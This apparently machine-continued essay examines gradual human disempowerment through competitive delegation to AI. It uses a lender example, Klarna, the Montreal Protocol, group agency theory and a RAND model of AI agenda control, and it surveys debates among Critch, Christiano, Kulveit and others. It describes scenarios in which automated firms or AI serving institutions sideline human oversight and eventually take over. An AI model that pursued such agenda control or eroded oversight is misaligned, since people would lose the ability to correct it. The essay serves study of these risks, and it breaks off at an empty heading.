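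The work also changes while the model is doing it. Suppose a lender received 200 applications a day and had ten reviewers, who could each handle twenty. It then adopts a model that makes lending so much cheaper that applications rise to 20,000 a day. Returning to the old method would now take 1,000 reviewers, and the original ten could check only 1% of the applications. The lender may also have stopped interviewing applicants and collecting documents the model doesn't use, so reviewers would have little information to work from.

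Hendrycks and colleagues describe the speeding-up of work as part of what they call self-reinforcing dependence. AI first handles emails and administrative tasks, then complex projects and whole departments, and finally supply chains that no person could manage. This dependence and the loss of skills lead to what they call irreversible entanglement, in which essential infrastructure and markets would risk collapse without AI.

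They argue for this sequence without measuring it, but a formal model supports part of it. In Huang and Vishnoi's *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people rely more on AI when it appears to do better than they do alone, and their skill decays as they rely on it. They can settle into a stable state of either high or low skill, and better AI can increase the number of starting points that lead to low skill. If the amount of delegation is fixed, however, there is only one stable state. This suggests that a lender could avoid the spiral by reserving a set share of applications for people, however well the AI performs, though a very small share might still leave them with little skill.

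Rivals can make it expensive for an organisation to give its reviewers time to step in. If nine lenders answer applicants in ten seconds and the tenth takes two days, many good borrowers won't wait for the tenth. If it speeds up to keep them, its reviewers may be as capable as ever, but they will no longer have time to act. The lender can't fix this by training them better, and it may be able to slow down only if its rivals do too. Whether a group can have control is a separate problem.

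### Klarna's reversal

The payments company Klarna took a decision back. By 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was boasting that AI had helped it shrink from 3,800 employees to 2,000, according to Gizmodo. He attributed the cuts to people leaving, not to layoffs. Klarna said its chatbots had handled two-thirds of customer-service conversations within a month of launch and were doing the work of 700 agents.

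In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and had ended up with "lower quality". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna began testing a scheme in which remote workers log in to work, much as Uber drivers do, and that Siemiatkowski wanted customers to always be able to reach a person.

Klarna met the five conditions fairly easily. Bad customer service is quick to notice and not hard to understand. Klarna had paused hiring for only a little over a year and still used a few thousand human agents through outside contractors, so it had never lost its alternative to AI. New agents probably need only weeks of training. The reversal was also only partial. Fortune (2025) reports that Klarna kept its policy of not replacing employees who leave, and made an exception only for freelance customer-service agents.

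The case is good evidence that a firm can reverse its delegation to AI, since this one was under competitive pressure, found that it had gone too far, and hired people again. It is much weaker evidence that a lender could do the same if its model's mistakes stayed hidden for ten years and its last experienced reviewer left in the second year.

### Costly, impossible and unwanted reversals

Losing skills usually makes reversal costly but not impossible. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models a threshold below which people's abilities do not recover when AI use returns to its earlier level. Even then, apprenticeships, protected practice and deliberate retraining can rebuild them. A lender in this position would have to pay for several years of training, because switching off the model would not bring its old abilities back.

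A single organisation can also hire people from elsewhere, so reversal will rarely be strictly impossible while anyone still has the skills. More often the organisation can't afford it. A lender that would go bankrupt before its new reviewers were ready can't take the decision back, although a richer lender with the same model and staff might do so easily.

Sometimes an organisation keeps using AI only because it has no reason to stop. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), once AI is cheaper than people after allowing for risk, work never returns to people, provided that human costs stay the same and switching costs are negligible. The paper calls this irreversibility, but an organisation does not lose control by choosing to keep AI when it could switch back at almost no cost.

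The two situations look identical from outside because both lenders use their models year after year. A lender could find out which situation it is in by switching its model off for a day every few months and having people make the decisions. If it keeps postponing this test because the disruption would be too great, that is evidence that it would struggle to take the decisions back.

### The electricity objection

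No modern hospital could give up electricity, yet nobody says that hospitals have lost control to it. Dependence alone therefore doesn't show a loss of control. If it did, people would also have lost control to clean water and writing. Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of AI to a power grid also counts against their word "irreversible", because shutting off a grid is very disruptive but possible.

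Dependence can increase control. A hospital can't choose to do without electricity, but electricity lets it treat far more patients, so in Chin and colleagues' terms it gains control at a higher level. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation has not lost power. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those judgements.

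That exception separates AI from electricity. Electricity powers whatever machines the hospital chooses to run, but it doesn't decide which patients to admit. A power cut is also obvious within a second, engineers understand what causes it, and hospitals keep generators. A hospital thus meets most of the five conditions, even though it couldn't go without power for long. A lender with no reviewers may not notice that its model is approving bad loans, may not understand why if it does notice, and may have nobody else to make the decisions.

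Some uses of AI are much more like electricity. A lender that can't operate without AI might still be able to check its model's decisions, change its criteria or buy a different model. It would depend on AI in general but could take back any particular decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not count this kind of dependence as disempowerment. Being able to buy another model helps much less, though, if nobody at the lender can tell which model is better.

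## Whether humanity as a whole can have control, and lose it

A lender can switch off its model for a day to find out whether it could go back to making its own decisions. Nobody can run that test on humanity, and some writers doubt that humanity has ever controlled the direction of technology. If they are right, competitive delegation can't make humanity lose control, whatever it does to particular lenders and borrowers.

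### The objection that humanity never had control

In his essay *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), the engineer Edward Lee denies that people are losing control of technology, because he thinks they never had any. He asks who the "we" in his title refers to. If it means everyone alive, he finds the idea that 7.8 billion people collectively control anything absurd.

Lee also argues that technology is more a product of evolution than of human design. He has written software for forty years and for most of that time considered it his own creation. He now thinks that programming tools, existing code and the surrounding culture shaped it more than his decisions did. He quotes the philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copy the boats that come home, and the bad ones sink before anybody can copy them, so the sea in effect determines the design. Similarly, if investors abandon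 lenders that keep human reviewers, the market can end up without reviewers although nobody planned it. Lee (2024) adds in *Are We In Control?* that bad outcomes could follow even if engineers made every deliberate design decision ethically.

Lee thinks people can nudge the process with incentives, penalties and education, and that gentle nudging can turn even a supertanker. But if people can steer the process this way, they have some control over it and could lose that control. Lee's argument therefore counts against complete control from above, but is compatible with partial, clumsy control. People could lose some of that partial control if, for instance, governments found it harder to influence automated firms than firms that need workers.

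*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a milder version of the objection, which is that Kulveit and colleagues' argument assumes institutions serve people well enough today for mistakes to get corrected. If that assumption is too generous, much of what they build on it needs another look. This is a fair warning that people may have less to lose than the argument assumes, but it doesn't show that they have nothing to lose, since a government that serves its citizens badly could still serve them worse.

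In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further than Lee. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In their view, humanity is less like a ship's captain than like a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but it will still reach the valley floor.

Barnett and colleagues point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for two rival inventors of the telephone filed papers on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, currency and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues know that people have held some technologies back but don't think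 these cases prove much. Countries could restrain nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing else can replace them, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. He also cites renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. His best objection is that nobody can test the Mechanize view. Whenever people hold a technology back, the view's defenders can say it offered no decisive advantage. They could answer this objection by listing the decisive technologies in advance, but they chose their examples knowing how each had turned out. Drago is less convincing when he argues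 that people who really believed in inevitability would have no need to act on it, because Barnett and colleagues claim only that the destination is fixed and openly want to get there sooner.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, even if they can't forgo it. This concession is their most important point for competitive delegation, because delegation is a way of using AI. Ten lenders could all own excellent loan models and still pay people to check them. *Human agency at stake*, an essay responding to the same debate, similarly argues that automation is inevitable but that its inevitability isn't what curtails human agency. Barnett and colleagues would probably answer that competition forces firms to use AI fully as well as to build it. Whether it does depends on whether people can act together to limit that use.

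### The ozone layer

People have acted together to limit a technology at least once. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required countries only to cut CFCs by about half. Later amendments required a phase-out, every member state of the United Nations joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Chin and colleagues cite this as a working control loop on the scale of humanity, in which people sensed the damage, decided on a ban and carried it out.

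The treaty also changed the incentives. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and from 1990 it included a fund to help poorer countries pay to phase them out. Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

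Barnett and colleagues could reasonably group CFCs with nuclear power, because industry found affordable substitutes. Few companies made the chemicals, and no country gave up its security by banning them. The case refutes the claim that humanity never steers technology, but it is weak evidence that humanity could restrain something that gives an army a decisive advantage. It is better evidence that the lenders could give up unchecked lending, because they could keep their models, just as people kept their refrigerators when they gave up CFCs.

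It is less clear that *humanity* did this, because government negotiators wrote the treaty, a handful of companies changed what they made, and most people had no part in either. Lee's question about who "we" are still needs an answer.

### What makes a group an agent

The standard account of when a group counts as an agent comes from *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises it, an agent must have beliefs about the world and desires or preferences, and be able to process both and act on them. None of this requires a brain, so companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can qualify. A crowd waiting for a train doesn't qualify, although everyone in it is an agent.

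Groups have trouble holding consistent beliefs. Suppose three lenders vote on whether to bring their reviewers back. Each thinks they should bring them back only if both house prices are about to fall and a fall would make unchecked loans fail together.

| | Are prices about to fall? | Would unchecked loans fail together? | Bring reviewers back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lender B | Yes | No | No |
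| Lender C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each lender is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for bringing reviewers back, and a majority still votes against it. List and Pettit call this a discursive dilemma. A group can avoid it with a rule, such as voting only on the first two questions and letting the answers settle the third. The group may then do something most of its members oppose, as it would here. Such a rule also gives members a reason to lie, because lender B could block the reviewers' return by pretending to think prices will hold. Still, a group with such a rule can form a view of its own and act on it.

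The ten lenders have no such rule. They may all believe the same things about the market, but they have no joint aims and nobody acts for them. They could become an agent by forming an association with votes, a budget and penalties.

Humanity is much further from qualifying. International scientific bodies produce something like shared beliefs, and the United Nations has adopted development goals, which Chin and colleagues count as set on humanity's behalf. But no institution can reliably get the world's governments and firms to act on those goals. Chin and colleagues also write that humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people. This fits awkwardly with their first condition for control, the ability to set goals, and with their remark that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat". Goals that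 emerge from markets and arguments are more like Alain's boats than like a driver's choices.

A looser group can still come close to being an agent for one purpose. When governments acted to protect the ozone layer, they had a common aim, shared scientific assessments and a procedure for changing the rules. They have nothing comparable for deciding how much work firms and armies should hand to AI.

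Even when a group is an agent, its control isn't necessarily human control. List (2021) compares AI systems with group agents such as firms and states, which are also non-human, goal-directed agents. If firms steered the world towards their own goals, the result might therefore be one that few people chose. AI systems might also form group agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) develops a mathematical account of collective agency, but leaves to later work the question of when it will emerge, including in networks of AI systems. If the lenders' ten models ever acted as a single agent, defenders of the collective-action reading could no longer be sure that control hadn't been lost *to* something.

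### What a group can do without being an agent

A group may be able to do something together even if it isn't an agent. In one example from Virginia Held's *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), strangers in a subway car see one passenger attack another. They belong to no organisation, but they could stop the attacker together. Held also considered harder cases, in which the right action isn't obvious and the strangers would first have to organise themselves.

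In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (2012), Holly Lawford-Smith asked how we can establish what a collective is able to do. Felix Pinkert's *What We Together Can (Be Required to) Do* (2014) is about the same question for groups that aren't agents. These philosophers were mainly interested in what groups ought to do, but nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, so they needed an account of what groups *can* do. Joint ability is what a group could bring about if all its members acted together, whether or not they will.

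Game theorists have a precise version of this idea. A coalition, which can be any set of players, is *effective* for an outcome if its members have strategies that guarantee the outcome whatever everyone else does. Let *N* be the set of all players, *C* the coalition and *X* the set of outcomes it wants. Then *C* is effective for *X* if

there is a joint strategy *s* for *C* such that, for every joint strategy *t* of the players outside *C*, the outcome of (*s*, *t*) is in *X*.

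Because the coalition chooses first, it has to find one plan that works against every response, which is harder than finding a good reply once it knows what the others have done.

Suppose *X* is human review at every lender. All ten lenders together are effective for *X*, because they can all employ reviewers. No smaller group of them is, because any lender left out can refuse. A regulator with the power to order review would be effective on its own.

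The definition does not depend on motives, so the ten lenders count as effective even though each would gain $2 million by breaking their agreement. This fits the collective-action reading, according to which they could have kept human review but didn't.

A participant in an online discussion of gradual disempowerment suggested an extreme standard: humanity has control if whatever it unanimously chose would happen. Game theorists would say that the coalition of everyone is effective for every outcome it might choose. The participant noted that humanity already lacks control by standards that require less agreement. Most citizens of a liberal democracy may want a company to shut down a data centre, but they can't reliably force it to, because the law protects the company too. Someone else replied that a large enough majority could change the law if it cared enough.

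Majorities often fail to get what they want because constitutions are meant to restrain them, so their failures don't show that people have lost control. Testing whether people can get what they unanimously want avoids that problem, but the test is very easy to pass, and a group that failed it would be in serious trouble. For example, if everyone on Earth wanted a data centre off, including its owners and engineers, one of them would switch it off.

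### Seven of ten

The lenders could fail it without any AI system resisting them. Suppose all ten have dropped their reviewers, but the former reviewers still remember the job and would come back if asked. Each lender's old team could check 1.5 times as many loans as that lender makes. Checking all ten lenders' loans would then take at least seven teams, because six could check only nine lenders' worth.

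Over the years, the former reviewers retire or lose touch with the work. After three teams have gone, the ten lenders can still restore human review by agreeing to do so. After the fourth has gone, they no longer can, because a tenth of the market's loans would go unchecked even if all ten signed an agreement and kept it.

Nobody would notice this happen, because no lender would be using reviewers the day before or the day after, and the fourth team's departure would look exactly like the third's.

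The example suggests that the collective-action and loss-of-control readings describe two stages of one process, with the first causing the second. Until the fourth team goes, the lenders have a coordination failure, because they could have human review if they chose it together, but they don't. Afterwards they have lost control, because no joint choice could bring human review back. Much of the dispute would then be a question of fact, which someone could investigate by counting the remaining teams.

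The line between having joint ability and losing it is less sharp in practice. The six remaining teams could train new people, so the lenders might be unable to restore full review this quarter but able to do it by next year. That delay would be too long if house prices fell next month, but would hardly matter if they held for a decade. The loss becomes lasting only when too few people are left to teach the others. The example also assumes that people must check every loan. Lenders who could check nine-tenths of them would still be far better off than lenders who could check none, so in most real cases joint ability would probably decline gradually.

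### An ability that nobody can use

Defenders of the loss-of-control reading can object that this draws the line too late. Imagine ten strangers in ten cities who each know one digit of the code to a safe but don't know who the others are. Each could do their part in opening the safe, yet it would be odd to say that the strangers control it, because nobody can get them to act together. Chin and colleagues' definition of control also requires people to achieve their goals *reliably*, and lenders who would each gain by breaking an agreement can't reliably achieve human review, even if all ten teams are ready to do it.

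But if control requires a way to trigger the group's ability, the lenders may not have controlled the market's safety even when all ten had reviewers, which brings back Lee's objection. The loss-of-control reading needs a standard of control that the lenders met before delegating but fail afterward.

Some cases do fit such a standard. Suppose the lenders once had an association that could set rules and fine its members, or a regulator whose staff could tell a sound loan from a bad one. If the association breaks up, or the regulator's experts leave and nobody replaces them, the lenders lose their means of acting together. They have then lost control, even though all ten teams are still available and their joint ability is intact.

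Where no such body ever existed, the lenders had an ability they couldn't use. When the fourth team goes, the lenders lose only the chance to gain control of the market's safety, but that chance can matter a great deal. The Staffordshire pottery firms could not agree on restrictions among themselves in 1863, but they got them a year later because Parliament could still impose them. A law requiring human review would achieve much less if hardly anyone in the market knew how to review a loan.

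### Measuring who decides

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to track such changes. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They suggest measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

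They describe three ways AI can erode human agency, which a lender's loan committee can illustrate. Suppose the committee has five people who decide by majority vote. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all entirely human.

In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in decisions. If the lender cuts the committee to three people, any two can decide, which leaves only three minimal coalitions.

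In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power. If the lender gives two of its five seats to AI models, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one is entirely human. Six contain two people and one model, and three contain one person and both models. The three people still hold a majority of the seats, but they can outvote the models only if all three agree.

In *AI agenda control*, an AI system shapes which options people see. The committee could keep its five human members while a model chose which applications reached them. Counting the votes wouldn't reveal this change. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this mechanism the most subtle because people wouldn't even know about the options that AI had excluded.

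Some evidence suggests that this kind of influence can last. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on about 5,000 users of the social network X. Turning on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. The experiment concerned individual opinions, so it doesn't show that AI has taken over any collective decision.

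Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The most familiar example in social choice theory is a dictator, a coalition of one. But the description also fits a group that requires unanimity, because its only decisive coalition is the whole group. The size and membership of the coalition therefore matter as much as there being only one.

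Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from such a state. The AI systems in charge would have to decide to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. Only the first requires AI systems that hold power themselves. The other two could apply to the ten lenders, whose models have no plans.

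He suggests watching for warning signs in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a single AI system has authority over. The trend matters more than any one figure, since each step may be sensible on its own. But the signs can mislead. If a lender's reviewers overrode 8% of recommendations one year and 1% the next, they might have stopped paying attention, or the model might have improved. Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

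The model fits committees, parliaments and other bodies that already have a way of deciding. It is harder to apply to a market, where nobody votes on the overall result. While at least seven teams remain, only all ten lenders together can restore human review, and once fewer than seven remain, no group of lenders can. If a regulator could order and organise review by itself, it would be a decisive coalition of one. Judged only by the size of that coalition, the market would resemble a dictatorship, although people could steer it much more easily than a market in which ten lenders each had a veto.

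## Whether AI that obeys its owners would prevent the outcome

The ten lenders' models do what the lenders want, but each lender still loses $7 million a year. Competitive delegation can therefore go wrong even when every AI obeys its owner, at least in one market. Since 2021, researchers have argued about whether the same is true of civilisation as a whole.

Their argument amounts to testing what causes the bad outcome by supposing that competition continues unchanged, but every AI system reliably does what the one person or organisation it serves wants (single-principal alignment). The AI is at fault if this would prevent the outcome; otherwise, the fault lies in how people deal with each other.

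### Critch's automated companies

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the debate its main example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In it, software companies start selling "management assistants" that run a firm's staff more profitably than its managers do, and firms that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other until, as a group, they need nothing from anyone else. Their former employees get generous retirement packages, and everyone enjoys very cheap goods.

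Then regulators, courts and boards fail to supervise the companies. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Courts find no harm to punish, because they judge antitrust cases by whether consumers benefit, and consumers do. Even board members no longer know whether their companies are serving people. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

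Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, firms automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls what they describe a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

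Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that in such cases it makes more sense to look at the market's structure, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, than at what particular firms do. Critch doesn't claim that structure is the only cause, and he recommends both milder competition and AI systems with strong preferences against human extinction.

His retellings change who automates what, and when, but in all of them the companies' real goals are an opaque product of training. The test of causes requires a version in which every company's AI does what its shareholders want, and he doesn't provide one.

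### Kosoy and Christiano's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), objected that Critch's companies are an ordinary alignment failure, because their AI systems don't serve their own users and owners. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked at which decision an obedient AI executive would start harming the people it works for, and why it wouldn't explain the problem to the board. An obedient company could automate fully, produce as cheaply as possible and still pay the proceeds to its shareholders. If oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen for its shareholders as to secure electricity for its factories.

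Critch answered with a scenario in which the AI follows its instructions throughout. At first, a company's board meets its AI chief executive regularly to check that the company is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that it will then make more choices the board would dislike, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

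Christiano would still call this AI misaligned, because he considers a system that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants a central example of what alignment research should prevent. Critch uses the word differently. He treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding nearly aligned up to aligned, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The warning is fair for errors that compound, but it matters less for errors that don't. A lender whose model gets one loan in 10,000 wrong, for example, is barely affected.

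Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, remarked that removing either the misalignment or the lack of cooperation makes the story implausible. If he is right, the test can't determine who or what was at fault, because showing that the outcome depended on one failure doesn't show that the other was harmless. It then makes more sense to ask which of the two failures people could prevent more easily.

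Christiano thinks that obedient AI would let people stay alive and comfortable without falling far behind their competitors. If everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one group reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on living well, he estimates that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a loss closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

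Critch accepts that supporting people takes few resources in the long run, but he expects groups that ignore human values to gain a decisive advantage early on. He suspects that systems with a simple shared aim, such as production, will cooperate more easily than people whose values are complicated and conflicting. Christiano replied that firms in Critch's story compete for profit, so an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese one would do worse. As Critch says, automated firms could still strike deals that benefit both sides, but so could firms with obedient AI. Critch hasn't shown why competition would favour firms with disobedient AI.

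Carl Shulman, another participant, doubted that governments would let things go that far. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of about $130 trillion, so a handful of governments could force a slowdown. Leaders would have a selfish reason to do so if their AI advisers told them they were about to die. This resembles the lenders' market with three lenders instead of ten, where each lender bears enough of the harm to hold back.

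Someone in the same discussion answered with a scenario in which military leaders rely on AI that is loyal but poor at judging how conflicts unfold. It recommends automatic retaliation, and a false alarm starts a war too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman thought leaders were unlikely to hand irreversible decisions to such incompetent systems. He may be right, but his reply depends on the AI being good at forecasting as well as obedient.

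### Advisers who would warn their owners

The argument resumed in 2025, after Kulveit and colleagues had described how people might gradually lose influence without any AI seizing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this could happen if obedient AI cost little more than disobedient AI. He argued that people with power would ask their AI advisers how a new way of running a company or a state would affect them, and would choose something else if they learned they would lose control. They would not need to be generous or cooperate with each other, because shareholders and officials generally want to keep their power and would vote accordingly.

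Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, asked for a concrete story of how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of serving AI. He assumed, among other things, that AI systems would have no strong legal rights and that there would be no global war, and he agreed that people would struggle to restore such conditions once lost. Both men thought it more likely that power would end up with a small number of people.

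Advice alone wouldn't help the ten lenders, because they would drop their reviewers even if they all knew what would result. Advisers would help more if they could draft an agreement and check that everyone kept to it. Kosoy suggested that obedient AI could also design AI that is better at cooperating.

Such agreements may be hard to check, though. Tom Davidson described one obstacle while trying to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, an idea he is sceptical of. One country's AI can't verify another country's AI without inspecting how it was trained. The second country won't allow that, because the inspecting AI might pass on the country's secrets.

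But the lenders' example does not refute Greenblatt's claim. The lenders waste money, yet they still own their companies and decide what to do with what is left. A trap can make every owner poorer without giving AI any power over them. Greenblatt accepts that competition between owners could in principle leave them all with almost nothing, but he sees no plausible way for that to happen.

David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, proposed a simple model in which two teams of people and AI compete and the more powerful team survives. The people in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B tell their AI to do the same, but only in ways that keep the people in charge. Krueger predicts that team A survives and that its people are no longer in charge, even though the AI on both teams did as it was told.

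Greenblatt asked why only one team should survive, and instead imagined two AI companies, one ahead of the other by a random amount of up to three months. One of them, Company B, spends an extra month making its AI safe, so it finishes first only if it started more than a month ahead. The chance of that is one in three. If the month's work succeeds half the time, B has a one-in-six chance of winning with safe AI, compared with an even chance of winning without the delay. That is a threefold reduction, but it happens only once, and Greenblatt attributes it to failed alignment rather than gradual disempowerment.

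Krueger's model makes the outcome look more certain than it is, because it assumes that staying in charge puts people at a disadvantage every week and that any disadvantage is fatal. Real competitors often survive at a disadvantage, as a lender with loyal customers can. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether keeping control disadvantages people once or continually. If it does so continually and rivals can take over whoever falls behind, obedient AI won't be enough to prevent the outcome.

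David Duvenaud, another co-author, asked a related question about how hard it is to coordinate. If it is easy, obedient AI might get people out of such traps, but if it is hard, they might enter one knowingly. Krueger added that parties who would all gain by cooperating can still fail to agree on how to divide the gain. They might also make deals that suit them in the short term. For example, someone might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting the AI then take over their domain and do as it pleased. Once some people take such deals, others may have to do the same to keep up.

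Davidson thought this example relied on misaligned AI, since the person could otherwise leave everything to AI that represented their interests. Krueger disagreed, because people sometimes face bad trade-offs and put the present ahead of the future. Krueger's example shows that people could give up the future without any AI disobeying them. But it is hard to see why they would need to, unless AI that won't serve them later is more useful to them now.

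### AI that serves institutions

So far, "owner" has mostly meant a person. Kulveit thinks this hides the main problem, because firms and states will deploy much of the AI, and it will serve those institutions rather than the people nominally in charge. Those people already have less control than they seem to. A prime minister or chief executive gets status and money but spends much of the day doing what the institution requires.

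His example is the British Crown. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a say in what people paid and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides what people pay or how the money is spent.

Another participant objected that British monarchs didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne after challenging Parliament again. Later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those two. Losing control in this way would be closer to an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment. The Crown's history therefore gives little support to the idea that people lose control without a fight, though it is good evidence that formal authority can survive for centuries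 after real control has gone.

Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice that the state's AI was sidelining them and change its goals. Kulveit answered that they face a dilemma. If the AI serves the American state in general, officials may end up approving whatever it does. If it serves particular people, such as the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both citizens and the state would resist. The dilemma is real, but there are options in between. Armies and civil servants already take orders from elected leaders within limits that courts and legislatures enforce, and a state might be able to set similar limits for its AI.

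In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit considers giving every citizen a loyal AI. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are human and the citizen might outsmart them. With AI on both sides, the company can buy far more computing power. It may also gain because its AI systems could share information easily, whereas its employees now lose information and misunderstand each other. Millions of personal AIs with different goals would struggle to work together. Kulveit still thinks personal AI would help, but believes people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

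In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud gave a further reason for doubt. He expects governments to keep the most capable AI for themselves, because they won't want citizens to have AI that could organise a coup or an effective protest.

These arguments change the test of causes, because whether obedience would help depends on whose wishes the AI follows. A company's wishes can differ even from its owners' wishes. As one participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out, a company can raise its share price in ways that poison its own shareholders. An AI that raised the share price in this way would be obeying the company while harming its shareholders.

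Kulveit hasn't shown that institutions would go on to disempower everyone. Greenblatt replied that a company exists to benefit its shareholders, that death or disempowerment clearly wouldn't benefit them, and that they could vote for a different policy. This argument is most convincing where a few shareholders hold most of the votes, because shareholders with tiny stakes in hundreds of companies have much less influence over any of them.

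### Obedience and wisdom

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued both sides in a single comment. On the optimistic side, he agreed with Greenblatt that people don't want bad things to happen to them, so they will ask AI how to avoid those things, and it will tell them, perhaps suggesting new ways to cooperate. On the pessimistic side, he argued that AI built to satisfy people's preferences doesn't give them wisdom they lack. Some people want to keep a cherished belief, avoid conflict or not think too hard about an unpleasant subject. AI that respected those wishes would be obeying these people, even if they ended up miserable or dead.

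Byrnes thinks Christiano sometimes treats a terrible outcome as proof that the AI was misaligned. That inference fails if people want incompatible things, because no AI can satisfy all their wishes. A lender's directors may want both safe lending and a good result this quarter. If their model delivers the good quarter and the lender later collapses, the model has fulfilled one of their wishes but frustrated the other.

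Cooperation may also require almost everybody to be wise. Byrnes imagines that half the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty to stop a race, but the race continues because the other half consider the idea stupid.

Developers could build AI that gives more weight to people's considered, long-term wishes than to their passing ones. Byrnes's optimistic side welcomes this. But the wisdom would come partly from the developers, who may not be wise, and the AI would be changing people as well as obeying them. His pessimistic side concludes that people wouldn't really be in control, but his optimistic side considers that an exaggeration.

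The word "aligned" therefore has at least three meanings in this dispute. Critch's AI executive follows its board's instructions, and competition can clearly lead such a system to disaster. Kulveit uses the word for AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wishes without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks people could still be disempowered, while Davidson would worry much less about such AI than about AI that seeks power. In the most demanding sense, aligned AI does what humanity as a whole would want if it were wiser and better informed. Kulveit agrees that this would prevent the outcome, but that is almost true by definition.

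Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. People are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might handle difficult problems much better than they would. He thinks refusing to hand decisions to such AI could be a grave mistake, and that delegating to it could increase people's effective control, which is the most ambitious version of the exercise-of-control reading.

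Krueger, however, expects that checking whether an AI system is trustworthy will be very expensive, even if the system is perfectly aligned, and that firms that skip the checks will therefore beat firms that don't. Davidson's argument supports handing over decisions once people have good evidence that the AI will serve them, but not just because a rival has already done so.

### If a few people keep control

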